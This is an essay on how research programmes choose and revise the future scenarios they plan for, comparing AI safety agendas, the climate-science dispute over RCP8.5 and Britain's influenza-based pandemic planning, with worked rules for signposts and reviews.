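In April 2024, Convergence Analysis set out a programme to assess strategies across many AI scenarios rather than choose one. Its researchers planned to collect scenarios that others had published, find the factors on which they differ, and combine these factors into further scenarios. They would sort the results into *threat models*, which end in catastrophe, and *theories of victory*, which avoid it. Then they would collect proposed strategies, assess each one across the scenarios, and recommend those that best reduce existential risk across all the plausible scenarios.

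Convergence Analysis designed its programme to cover many futures mainly because forecasters can't agree on one, even after months of debate. It also hoped to find actions that would each prevent several catastrophes. If one scenario doesn't occur, most of the work is still useful.

The plan looks for strategies that do acceptably across a whole set of futures, but it gives special attention to transformative AI within ten years, because society would have little time to adapt. This adds Karnofsky's argument from leverage to the search for breadth, and the two conflict. A strategy that does acceptably in every future may be poor when only three years are left, while a good emergency measure may look wasteful across the whole set. The programme would need to specify how much extra weight it gives short timelines, since a different weight could change its recommendations.

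It also recognised that a detailed account of how someone might build advanced AI could help people build it sooner, a risk that planners in other fields seldom face. Its researchers therefore planned to publish general insights and hold back technical details. This protects against misuse but makes the scenarios harder for outsiders to criticise.

### Stating assumptions without a story

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, states five assumptions about AI development instead of describing a company, year or sequence of events. It gives reasons for each assumption and explains how it affects the team's research.

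| Assumption | Consequence for the research |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using roughly today's methods for the foreseeable future | Study the neural networks that companies train now |
| AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability | Find ways for AI to help people supervise AI that they can't check alone |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and 2030 is plausible | Prefer safety measures that developers could apply at short notice |
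| AI may speed up AI research, and so its own improvement | Prepare for less time between one level of ability and the next, and use AI in safety research |
| Ability will grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, without large sudden jumps | Test measures on current models and correct them as models improve |

A set of assumptions describes a whole class of futures, so the researchers don't need to know whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2039, or whether the first company to build it is American. A critic can also attack one assumption without rewriting a story. Someone who thinks AI may suddenly become far more capable can reject the fifth row and see at once that tests on weak models would no longer predict how strong ones behave. Getting that assumption wrong would do the most damage, because Google DeepMind's plan for finding its own mistakes depends on it. If developers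 abandoned today's methods, much of the technical work would also lose its value, but researchers would probably have time to notice.

Shah and colleagues work from assumptions instead of a story, which also has a drawback. Their assumptions don't cover rival governments, frightened employees or a leader who ignores the safety team, so they don't prompt anyone to plan for these. The agenda concentrates on deliberate misuse and on AI that acts against its developers' intentions. It leaves aside what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, where many people and organisations cause harm together although none of them is clearly at fault. An arms race is the obvious example, and Barnett and Scher devote much of their agenda to it. A technical team can reasonably leave such problems to others, but a funder who supported only technical teams would be funding nobody to work on them.

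### Leaving distant questions to later researchers

All these agendas include some work on AI far more capable than today's. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, written around the start of 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a third author argued that people should postpone ("punt") much of this work. They were writing about AI strategy, the study of what people should do about AI, rather than laboratory research.

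They argue that there are many more open questions than people to work on them, but that AI will at some point greatly increase humanity's capacity to do this research. They suggest treating the "early period" as ending a month or two after that capacity reaches 100 times its present level. They roughly guess that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Finding an answer now adds very little to what AI systems will do anyway, unless the answer helps people before then or lets those systems start this research sooner or do it better.

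Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also doubt that anyone can reliably work back across several eras. This would mean imagining the distant future, deciding what has to precede it, and continuing back to the present. Each later stage differs more from today's world, and people in it have options that nobody today would think of. As with the assumptions in a detailed scenario, the chances of getting each stage right multiply, so a planner should trust a long chain less than any single stage in it.

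They therefore recommend planning only for the medium term, perhaps until the world economy has grown a hundredfold, and asking what would leave people well placed when the early period ends. In their view, designing laws for coexistence with superintelligent agents and deciding how to divide up the galaxies can wait. They want researchers to ask now how AI will affect governments and courts in the next few years, which checks on power will stop working, and which kinds of work are best to automate first.

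This is a serious objection to the more ambitious parts of the other agendas, but a much weaker one to working backward over a short period. Jurkovic worked back three years, and Karnofsky's company is one year from its goal. The INRAE researchers looked almost thirty years ahead, but they already understood vineyards and could expect them to work in much the same way in 2050.

How much work to postpone also depends on how confident people are that later researchers will do it. In a discussion of the essay, one commenter considered a probability *q* that later researchers will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. Present work then matters mainly in the other cases, so its expected value is multiplied by about 1 − *q*. If *q* is 50%, the value halves. But research topics differ so much in value that the best distant one could still be worth more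 than the best near one.

The commenter then assumed that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the total work on a question adds the same value. The best amount of work is then proportional to the question's importance multiplied by 1 − *q*. If two questions are equally important and one cannot be postponed, the other should get a third of the effort if its *q* is 50%, and about 9% if its *q* is 90%. On this view, the chance of later help is a reason to reduce distant work but not to exclude it.

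Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but not all of the framing. He said researchers should plan specifically for the worlds where help doesn't arrive, and ask how much they could change in those worlds. He also thought that *q* could exceed 90% for some questions. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have expected humanity to have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. The commenter thought such confidence was rarely justified, because an AI company might keep the best tools to itself, AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy, or people might need the answer early, since persuading others takes years.

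Some work can't wait, even if advanced AI is certain to help later. A country that wants to detect a new virus has to install equipment, train staff and reach agreements with hospitals, and better analysis doesn't speed up the physical construction. Building a political coalition also takes years. Other choices are hard to undo. If companies get used to treating AI systems in a certain way, they may continue even after the evidence no longer supports it, so some commenters wanted research on AI welfare to begin before norms settle.

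Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for much of this. They want researchers to find out early when each distant problem will arise, which choices will be hard to reverse, and where a first coalition would help. They recommend a quick first answer even to questions that can probably wait, in case that judgement is wrong. They make an exception for basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is, because AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones. They also say that other approaches, including following one's curiosity, are sometimes appropriate.

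The rule has so many exceptions that it is best understood as requiring anyone who proposes a distant question to explain why it can't wait. Forethought, where Cotton-Barratt publishes, works on both near-term and distant questions. In October and November 2026 it published articles on automated alignment research and on whether America could slow its AI development, as well as one on whether the first country into space could lock out everyone else. The essay lists space governance among the topics to postpone, but an irreversible lockout is the kind of exception it allows.

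### The criterion each agenda used

None of these agendas relies on probability, plausibility or global scope alone. The table sorts them by the main reason for each agenda's choice of future.

| Agenda | Future assumed | Main reason for choosing it | What is lost if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's nearcast | Transformative AI soon, in a world like today's | Leverage, and ease of picturing it | Plans that need months of delay |
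| Jurkovic's plan | AGI around the end of 2027 | Probability, by his own forecast | Long training and slow research that people gave up |
| Barnett and Scher | An agreed halt, with three alternatives | Desirability | Detailed designs for enforcing a halt |
| Convergence Analysis | Many futures, with extra weight on early ones | Global scope, then leverage | Little in any one future, but the advice may be too general |
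| Google DeepMind | Any future that fits five assumptions | Plausibility | Confidence in tests on weaker models |
| *Which questions can't we punt?* | Fairly gradual progress, with AI help for later researchers | Leverage | Answers to distant questions, if help comes too late |

Jurkovic comes closest to planning for the most probable future, and his plan is the easiest to check because it includes dates. Agendas more often choose a scenario for its leverage, or how much research would matter there, which makes sense when forecasts disagree so widely. But anyone can claim that research matters most in their preferred scenario. Lifland and Siegmann at least gave figures, and their estimates of the effect of halving the field differed by a factor of seven. A funder who hears an argument from leverage should ask for a comparable estimate in at least one other scenario.

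Barnett and Scher plan for a halt because they consider it desirable and hope to make it likelier. Unlike the other reasons for choosing a scenario, this one isn't refuted by evidence that the scenario is unlikely. But they need to name a government or company that would act differently because of their research, as does any planner who hopes to change the odds.

The agendas are also less diverse than the table suggests. Karnofsky, Jurkovic and Google DeepMind all assume that developers will reach advanced AI with roughly today's training methods. Barnett and Scher's off switch depends mainly on controlling large numbers of specialised chips. A new method that needs few chips would damage all four programmes at once, so dividing a budget equally among them would protect a funder less than it might seem to. Barnett and Scher also ask how governments could control AI by means other than chips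 and security, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include which methods might produce powerful AI among the questions that shouldn't wait. Someone with a small budget could do more good by funding work on these two questions than by adding a little to the larger programmes.

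## Detecting that the chosen scenario is wrong

If someone found a way to train advanced AI on a few chips, Barnett and Scher's off switch would stop working. A funder would have to notice this and then change the research, which is often the harder step. Climate researchers and British emergency planners, for example, had good evidence against their main scenarios years before they gave them up.

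### How a scenario outlives its reasons

Researchers can all have good reason to keep a scenario that none of them believes in, because switching gets harder as more work depends on it. A planner who changes her mind in the first year only has to rewrite a document. Five years later, modellers have used months of supercomputer time to simulate the scenario, engineers have turned the results into local rainfall tables, and doctoral students have based their theses on those tables. A newcomer who picks a better scenario can't compare her findings with anyone else's, and most of the benefit goes to the people who follow her.

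Sometimes a scenario is chosen because its data are more complete than those for the alternatives. *Weathering Adaptation* (2019), on planning California's electricity grid, uses two climate pathways from a 2015 analysis for the state's water planning, which chose them when data for other pathways were less complete. *Weathering Adaptation* advises planners to revisit such choices regularly.

### A high pathway that became the expected future

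One of California's two pathways was RCP8.5, the highest of the four Representative Concentration Pathways. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) explains that climate modellers needed inputs quickly, and that new scenarios of society and its emissions would have taken years. From 2005 onwards, researchers therefore picked four heating pathways from existing work, one high, one low and two in between. Other teams were to work out later what kind of society could produce each one.

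RCP8.5, published in 2011, represented roughly the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, according to *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026). Global emissions had just grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, so a future of heavy coal use seemed realistic.

A very high pathway is also useful to scientists, whether or not it is likely, because it makes the effects of warming easier to detect. Rainfall in a region, for example, varies randomly from year to year, and averaging over *n* simulated years reduces that noise by a factor of √*n*. If warming changes the region's rainfall three times as much under a high pathway as under a low one, a modeller needs only a ninth as many simulated years to see the change equally clearly. The developers of the pathways mentioned this strong signal as an advantage.

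RCP8.5 then also became the baseline for comparing worlds with and without climate policies, because it was the only one of the four pathways that assumed no such policies. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk scenario. But *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020) quotes a passage in which RCP8.5's developers called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case". People who took it for the expected future therefore had some grounds for doing so.

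In Google Scholar, Pielke and Ritchie found more than 8,500 papers from the beginning of 2020 to mid-June 2021 that used scenarios they consider implausible, or about 16 a day. Almost 7,200 used RCP8.5 and nearly 1,500 used its successor, SSP5-8.5. In *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, Pielke (2026) estimates that researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day with RCP8.5 in early 2020, and now publish about 30 a day with one or both scenarios. These figures don't quite agree with the earlier count, and all of them include both papers that treat the pathway as the expected future and papers that treat it as an extreme. For example, *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026) uses RCP8.5 as the more extreme of two pathways.

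### The dispute over RCP8.5

In *Emissions*, a January 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, arguing that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. The worst case, RCP8.5, has coal use growing about fivefold by the end of the century, which a 2017 paper had already called exceptionally unlikely. Annual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, when their growth flattened. Over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

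Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year. They compared the total carbon dioxide emitted since 2005 with the total in each pathway, and RCP8.5 fitted best. In *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, an announcement from their institute, Woodwell Climate, they argue that choosing any other pathway for those fifteen years would mean assuming emissions cuts that never happened. They also consider RCP8.5 the best guide to risks up to 2050, and warn against concentrating on a distant future that nobody can know.

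Total emissions are a sensible measure because warming depends mostly on the total. But the same total can come from rising or falling annual emissions, and a planner who looks ahead to 2100 needs to know which. The match also depended on the age of the pathways. In the newer set, two medium scenarios fit recent totals much better than SSP5-8.5 does.

A better argument for studying very high warming is that it could happen even if emissions stay well below RCP8.5. The climate may respond more strongly than expected, and warming may release more carbon from soils and oceans. A commenter at RealClimate (2020), a site run by climate scientists, accepted that people were misusing RCP8.5 but insisted that policymakers, like engineers, have to consider worst cases. This justifies testing a sea wall against 4°C of warming, but not telling a city that 4°C will happen if nothing changes. *High radiative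 forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* puts the probability that emissions in 2100 exceed those in SSP5-8.5 well below 1%.

### What replaced it

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates climate simulations around the world. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven scenarios for CMIP's next round. They consider emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. The estimates of emissions and warming in the table come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), in which Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

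| | SSP5-8.5 (previous round) | High (new) | Medium (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | None | Countries abandon existing policies | Policies of 2025 continue |
| Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 | About 7,600 billion tonnes | About 3,820 billion tonnes | About 2,810 billion tonnes |
| Warming by 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

The top of the range has fallen for the first time in four generations of scenarios. The gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path of current policies is about 1.7°C, and Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of it to real progress. The rest exists because the old baseline was never very likely. Researchers could have seen from emissions that the world was changing, but to find the original mistake they had to re-examine the assumptions about coal.

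The new set also drops several features that had kept the old scenario in use. It has no baseline without climate policy, and Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not "business as usual". They also did not try to match the heating levels of the previous round. The emissions in the new scenarios match observations up to 2023, and the first climate simulations are planned for spring 2026. In the previous round, the scenarios started from 2015 but the climate simulations weren't finished until 2020, so five years of the projected future had already passed.

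Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, and they warn readers not to treat Medium as the most likely scenario. Many readers will probably treat it that way anyway. An engineer who has to choose one design flood, for example, needs an expected future, and Medium looks very much like one because it assumes that current policies continue.

The long delay also did political harm. In May 2026, Donald Trump claimed that the United Nations' top climate committee, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), had admitted its projections were "WRONG!", although the IPCC neither produced RCP8.5 nor withdrew it. It would have been harder for him to make this claim if researchers had changed the scenario's label ten years earlier.

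Much of the research based on RCP8.5 is still usable if people read it by temperature instead of by date. A study of harvests in a world 3°C warmer is as informative as before, but Hausfather estimates that the Medium scenario reaches that level only around 2110, several decades later than RCP8.5 does. Reading by temperature works less well for sea level, which also depends on how long the warming has lasted. Any programme can protect its results by recording both the conditions under which they hold and the year planners expected those conditions.

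### Preparing for influenza

The British government bases the scale of its emergency plans on a *reasonable worst case*, the worst version of a risk that planners still consider plausible. In the 2017 *National Risk Register*, the reasonable worst case for pandemic influenza was up to half the population ill and as many as 750,000 deaths. For new infectious diseases, it was several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, but it killed on the scale of an influenza pandemic, and more than 235,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with it by the end of 2023.

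Influenza was a reasonable guess for the next pandemic, since it had caused the worst pandemics of the previous century. But the choice of disease also determined the response. In its 2011 strategy, the government assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. Planners stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against influenza, but they had no system for testing and tracing millions of people, which can slow the spread of a coronavirus.

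British planners had some warning that a coronavirus could cause a serious outbreak. In 2015 a traveller brought the coronavirus MERS to South Korea, where it infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals. The following year British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in an exercise called Alice, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. But the 2011 influenza strategy was still in force when Covid-19 arrived.

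A public inquiry under Heather Hallett published its first findings in July 2024, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024). NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, summarises the flaws it found in the assessment of risk:

- Planners relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
- They planned for the disease's effects instead of preventing its spread.
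- They didn't adequately consider how one risk could set off others.
- They neglected long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people.
- They didn't connect the assessment of risk closely enough with the strategy for dealing with it.

The last flaw matters even if the scenarios are good, because an official can add a coronavirus to the register without anyone hiring contact tracers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* also found that "groupthink" had often weakened the experts' advice. A reasonable worst case can distort decisions during an emergency too. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government acted slowly at first because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was.

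Hallett recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios. She wanted the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, to lead preparations for emergencies that affect the whole country and check whether other departments are ready. She also called for regular national exercises and for teams of experts from outside government to question the plans.

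The government responded in January 2025 by promising an academy to train people for emergencies and a national pandemic exercise, which it held that autumn under the name Pegasus. Its new *National Risk Register* no longer tied the pandemic to influenza, but still presented the risk through one reasonable worst case. Planning for a wider range of diseases is an improvement, as with the World Health Organization's move to families of viruses, but it only partly answers Hallett's main criticism. A single worst case can't represent both a mild disease that spreads before people feel ill and a deadly one that spreads afterwards, and the two need different preparations.

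### Writing down the assumptions

While planning for the American army, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a five-step method for finding such weaknesses. They described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993).

1. The planner lists the assumptions behind the plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false.
2. She identifies those that could fail during the plan's lifetime.
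3. For each of these, she names a signpost.
4. She looks for *shaping actions*, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. She looks for *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

The first step is the hardest because people seldom notice what they take for granted. It helps to ask why each item is in the plan. A British planner who asked why there was a stockpile of antivirals but no tracing system would have found the assumption that nobody can stop the spread. Health workers had contained SARS, a coronavirus, through isolation and tracing in 2003, so the assumption was already false for some diseases before the strategy was written. As a hedge, the government could have trained a few hundred tracers and signed contracts with laboratories.

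A research funder should add a date to each signpost and decide beforehand what will change if the assumption fails. Without a date, a team can always wait for more evidence. For coal use to grow fivefold in 90 years at a steady rate, it has to grow by about 1.8% a year, or 20% a decade. A programme that adopted RCP8.5 as its baseline in 2011 could have written: "If coal use has grown by less than 10% by 2021, we will move to a lower baseline and keep RCP8.5 only for testing extremes." Global coal use has levelled off, so under this rule the programme would have moved to a lower baseline in 2021, five years before CMIP changed its scenarios.

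Some signposts are much more informative than others. Suppose a funder gives its scenario a 40% chance. It picks a signpost that has a 20% chance of failing if the scenario is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. If the signpost fails, the scenario's probability becomes

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8)

or about 14%. If those chances of failure were 50% and 60%, the probability would only fall to about 36%, which would hardly justify changing anything. A planner should therefore ask of each proposed signpost how often it would fail even if the scenario were right.

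People who would lose their grants if an assumption failed shouldn't be the ones checking the signposts. Hallett's outside teams could do this for a research programme if they can see the original list of assumptions and add to it. They also need to report to someone who can reallocate funding, because, as Exercise Alice shows, a good question achieves little if nobody has to answer it.

### Grading *AI 2027*

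*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives dates, test scores and company revenues. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 and graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026. For each measurable prediction, the group compared actual progress with the progress the scenario predicted by then. Overall, it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be roughly on track.

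The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the overall figure depends on which ones they included and how they averaged them. But anyone who disagrees can repeat the grading, because the numbers are in the scenario.

In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. This estimate is rough, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. A safety programme built on *AI 2027* should then have postponed its deadlines by about a year. A two-year study that started in February 2026 would finish in February 2028, eleven months after the original date but a month before the new one.

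A funder cannot learn anything about the scenario's politics from the pace, so the politics need their own signposts. A programme could have started with a table like this one.

| Assumption taken from *AI 2027* | Signpost | When to check | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the scenario's schedule | The measured pace is at least 80% | January 2026 | Deadlines move back, and two-year studies become eligible |
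| One American company stays several months ahead | Rivals need at least three months to match its best model | Every six months | Money moves from work with the leader to tests that every company can use |
| China brings its leading AI researchers together in one national effort | The government merges the main teams | End of 2026 | Studies of a race between two national projects shrink |

The first assumption failed its test in early 2026, but that was no reason to drop the whole programme. Protecting models from theft, for example, is useful whether AI overtakes programmers in 2027 or 2028. A funder who had recorded only a belief in *AI 2027* as a whole would have had to defend the scenario or abandon it.

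### Revising too often

The opposite mistake is to follow every new forecast. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved four times between April 2025 and April 2026. A funder who restarted its programme each time would have started five programmes in a year without finishing any.

Changes of direction harm long projects most. Suppose a project takes five years and produces nothing useful until the end. If there is a 10% chance each year that the funder redirects it, the project has a 59% chance of being completed. If the yearly chance is 30%, the chance of completion falls to 17%. Good researchers will also notice how often the funder changes direction, and propose shorter projects.

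A funder can avoid some of this by revising only when a forecast crosses a date that a decision depends on. The two-year study would still finish well before Kokotajlo's April 2026 median of around mid-2029, so his new forecast was no reason to cancel it, though it might have justified turning down a new four-year study.

The time a project still needs matters too. Suppose an old project needs two more years and a new one would need five. They cost the same per year and would be equally valuable if their scenarios occurred, with probabilities *p* for the old project's scenario and *q* for the new one's. If the funder will have other good uses for the money afterwards, it can compare the expected value per remaining year. Switching is better only if

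*q*/5 > *p*/2

so the new scenario has to be more than two and a half times as likely as the old one. The money already spent doesn't enter into this, but the three years of completed work do, because they are why the old project is so close to the end. For a project that has barely begun, a much smaller change in the probabilities is enough.

Slow and fast work can also have separate review dates. A vine breeder needs to know that her fifteen-year project will be reviewed perhaps every five years, or sooner if a signpost named at the start fails. A team that tests current AI models can change its plans every few months with little loss.

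Frequent revision also makes it harder to compare new studies with old ones, which was one reason climate researchers kept RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues rely on a fixed set of standard experiments for that comparison, and these don't depend on any forecast. Modelling centres can run them in every round to see how their models have changed, so the scenarios can be revised as the world changes. An AI safety programme could do the same by testing every new detection method on one old model as well as on the latest, and the vine breeder could plant a few rows of the same old variety each year.
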